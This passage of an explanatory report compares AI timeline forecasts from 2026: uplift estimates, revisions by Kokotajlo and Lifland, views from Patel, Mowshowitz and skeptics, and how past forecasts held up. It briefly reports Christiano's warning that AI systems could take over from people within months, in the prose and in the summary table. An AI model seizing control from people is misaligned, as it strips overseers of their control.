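Both today's uplift and the doubling time are uncertain. METR's follow-up trial measured an uplift of at most about 1.2, which METR considered too low, while Anthropic's employees reported about 4. From the employees' answers, Kokotajlo's group estimates the doubling time at about three and a half months, after correcting for an unusually strong model. The table shows how these estimates change the date, with the final uplift kept at 20.

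| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | July 2028 | May 2029 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 |

The most disputed inputs therefore change the date by only two years if the exponential trend continues. A slowdown could delay it by much more.

In the full model, time horizons, uplift and revenue all give similar dates, which the group finds somewhat encouraging. But the three measures aren't independent, because the same recent AI models made all of them grow quickly, and the same forecasters judged what level of each would correspond to an Automated Coder.

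### The revisions of 2026

The group's medians for the Automated Coder moved earlier twice between January and August.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the change in April mainly to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Reaching one year instead of three takes about 1.6 fewer doublings, so at four months per doubling, that judgment brings the date forward by about six months, a third of the total change.

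The November revision was larger. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's assessment of Anthropic to calculate that AI alone had sped up progress to about 1.7 times its past rate. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

In August Kokotajlo had given an even chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By November all the forecasters in the group thought that one would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down substantially. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could do all white-collar work, before 2028. They compared several ways of dating the Superhuman AI Researcher:

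| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Simulations that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Each point on the capability index adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's tasks keep moving to higher levels of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift reported by employees keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

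The February date comes from keeping only the simulations in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times in November. These were rare, and most had a fast feedback loop from the start, so they reach the next milestone soon. When the group also required a speedup of only 1.2 times in May, the dates became later. Filtering makes sense if the model is basically right and its settings were too cautious. It is less reliable if the model is wrong in some other way, or if METR's estimate is too high. The group looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

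The other methods don't need the full model, but they all extend recent trends, and most of the data comes from Anthropic. If Anthropic had an unusually good year for reasons that won't last, several of these dates will be too early.

### Individual forecasts and the skeptics

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who compared AI research with mathematics, changed his forecast about as much as anyone. Early in 2026 he would probably have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected it by 2030 and thought 2027 was plausible. By superintelligence he means AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is closer to Top-Expert-Dominating AI than to a system that far surpasses everyone. He mentions the results in mathematics and how heavily AI researchers now use AI. Among OpenAI's researchers, the top tenth of users went from using about $1,000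 worth of coding agents a day in early summer to over $7,000 worth by the end of August. The increase is evidence that they find the agents useful, but it doesn't measure how much faster research has become.

Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, expects very rapid progress very soon. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over from people within 6 to 12 months, and that he wants companies to pause. This is a warning about a possible outcome, not a median date for superintelligence.

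Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. He thinks recent forecasts have moved in the right direction, but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, his crucial disagreement with Lifland is over what better benchmark scores imply. A person can expect scores to keep rising quickly and still think automating most real work will take much longer.

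Other skeptics don't offer a competing date. Ramez Naam thinks the feedback from AI improving AI research is far too weak to sustain itself, so faster research needn't lead to an intelligence explosion. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will spread gradually because companies and institutions change slowly. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect a delay before AI transforms the economy, but a weaker reason to expect one inside an AI company, which can use its own models immediately. The 2025 paper *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* argues against having AGI as a goal. It collects many incompatible definitions of AGI, which are a good reason to distrust any AGI date given without a definition.

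| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Later if companies or governments slow down |
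| Christiano | Possible AI takeover | Within 6 to 12 months of November 2026 | Development continues at its present pace |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027 | AI research becomes automated first |
| Superforecasters on LEAP | AGI | Median 2047 | Most panelists agree before 2100 that it exists |
| Experts on LEAP | AGI | Median 2050 | Most panelists agree before 2100 that it exists |
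| Grace and colleagues | Machines better at every task | 50% by 2047 | No major disruption to science |
| Erdil | AGI | Several decades | None stated |
| Kurzweil | Singularity | 2045 | Computing keeps getting cheaper on his curve |

Kurzweil's 2045 projection is close to the LEAP and AI Impacts dates, but those dates are for AI that can do people's work, which Kurzweil expects by 2029.

### How good recent forecasts have been

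Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared earlier predictions with what happened and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
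| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd had expected more progress in mathematics than most people did, yet he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. The experts on LEAP were also too cautious. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), gives their median estimate as a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040.

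Some forecasts were out of date almost immediately. In late 2025 the panel's experts, who were following AI closely, predicted that the best score on a test of very hard programming problems would reach 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the institute published the results. The test had only 15 problems, so this meant solving five, but the forecast was still off by five years.

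Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. While scores are low, they tend to multiply rather than go up by a fixed number of points, so if scores have risen from 2% to 4%, a later rise from 10% to 20% is more likely than one from 10% to 12%.

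These errors don't show that the earliest dates for superintelligence are right. The questions Todd scored were mostly about benchmarks and revenue over a year or two. He notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on total employment or GDP by now. When Epoch AI scored predictions about 2025, people who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it by then, but the difference could easily have been chance. So far, people's skill at predicting next year's benchmarks is of little help in deciding whose long-term dates to trust.

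*AI 2027* has been one of the more accurate forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the scenario's year-long transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August they put the pace at 70 to 90%. The scenario underestimated revenue, since it had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. By METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up research, progress was about five months ahead of the scenario, but it was still behind on other measures.

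### Forecasts that came too early

Earlier generations of AI researchers were often far too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. That year I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive before 2000.

Several more recent public predictions have also failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent ones and had settled five by September. AI did win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, as predicted. It did not make radiologists obsolete, become smarter than any human by the end of 2025 or join the workforce that year, and the site also counts Amodei's forecast about AI writing 90% of code as a miss.

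Five predictions are too few to give a reliable success rate, especially when the site chooses the most attention-grabbing ones. Several of the misses were about timing or how widely people would use AI. Amodei's forecast came true at Anthropic up to a year late, which fits Todd's rule of thumb that what company leaders promise in six months tends to take six to 18 months. If the rule also held over longer periods, a leader's forecast of AGI in two years would mean AGI in two to six years, but nobody has tested the rule on forecasts that long.

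Simon and Good had very little data on how machines were improving. Current forecasters can measure the trend in detail, so their dates deserve more weight. But the older predictions failed largely because the remaining work was much harder than it looked, and forecasters can't rule out the same problem today by measuring a trend in measurable tasks.

### What the large revisions mean

A forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next month should choose it now, so a well-judged forecast should move both earlier and later over time. The AI Futures Project told readers to expect that, but its published medians moved earlier in April and August, and so did its November forecast. Repeated moves in one direction suggest that the forecasters kept giving new evidence too little weight. Mowshowitz makes this criticism, arguing that people who changed their minds after METR's report should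 have done so months earlier, when the companies were already describing their acceleration.

The evidence for an acceleration was less clear at the time than it looks now. In the spring, Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AGI and an intelligence explosion were three to four years away if the trend continued, or one to two if progress was accelerating. Todd suggested testing this with Claude Mythos Preview, whose 80% time horizon should be about six hours if the model was as far ahead of the trend as Anthropic's index implied. METR measured about three hours, which counted against an acceleration. But Anthropic's later models stayed on the steeper trend.

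Most LEAP panelists have revised their views far less. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, experts raised their rating of how much AI will matter in 2040 by an average of 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and superforecasters raised theirs by 0.39. The same panel kept underestimating AI's progress, so its stability is partly a failure to learn from its errors. Its steady answers are therefore not necessarily more reliable than a date that moves by a year in a few months.

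The large revisions show that the exact dates are fragile. The AI Futures Project named METR's report as its biggest single source of evidence, and Patel begins his case with it. Patel also thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working with him on significant parts of his essay. When several forecasters move to similar dates within two weeks, much of their agreement is therefore best counted as one piece of evidence that many people have read. If METR's next assessment found a speedup of 1.3 times, many of these dates would probably move later again.
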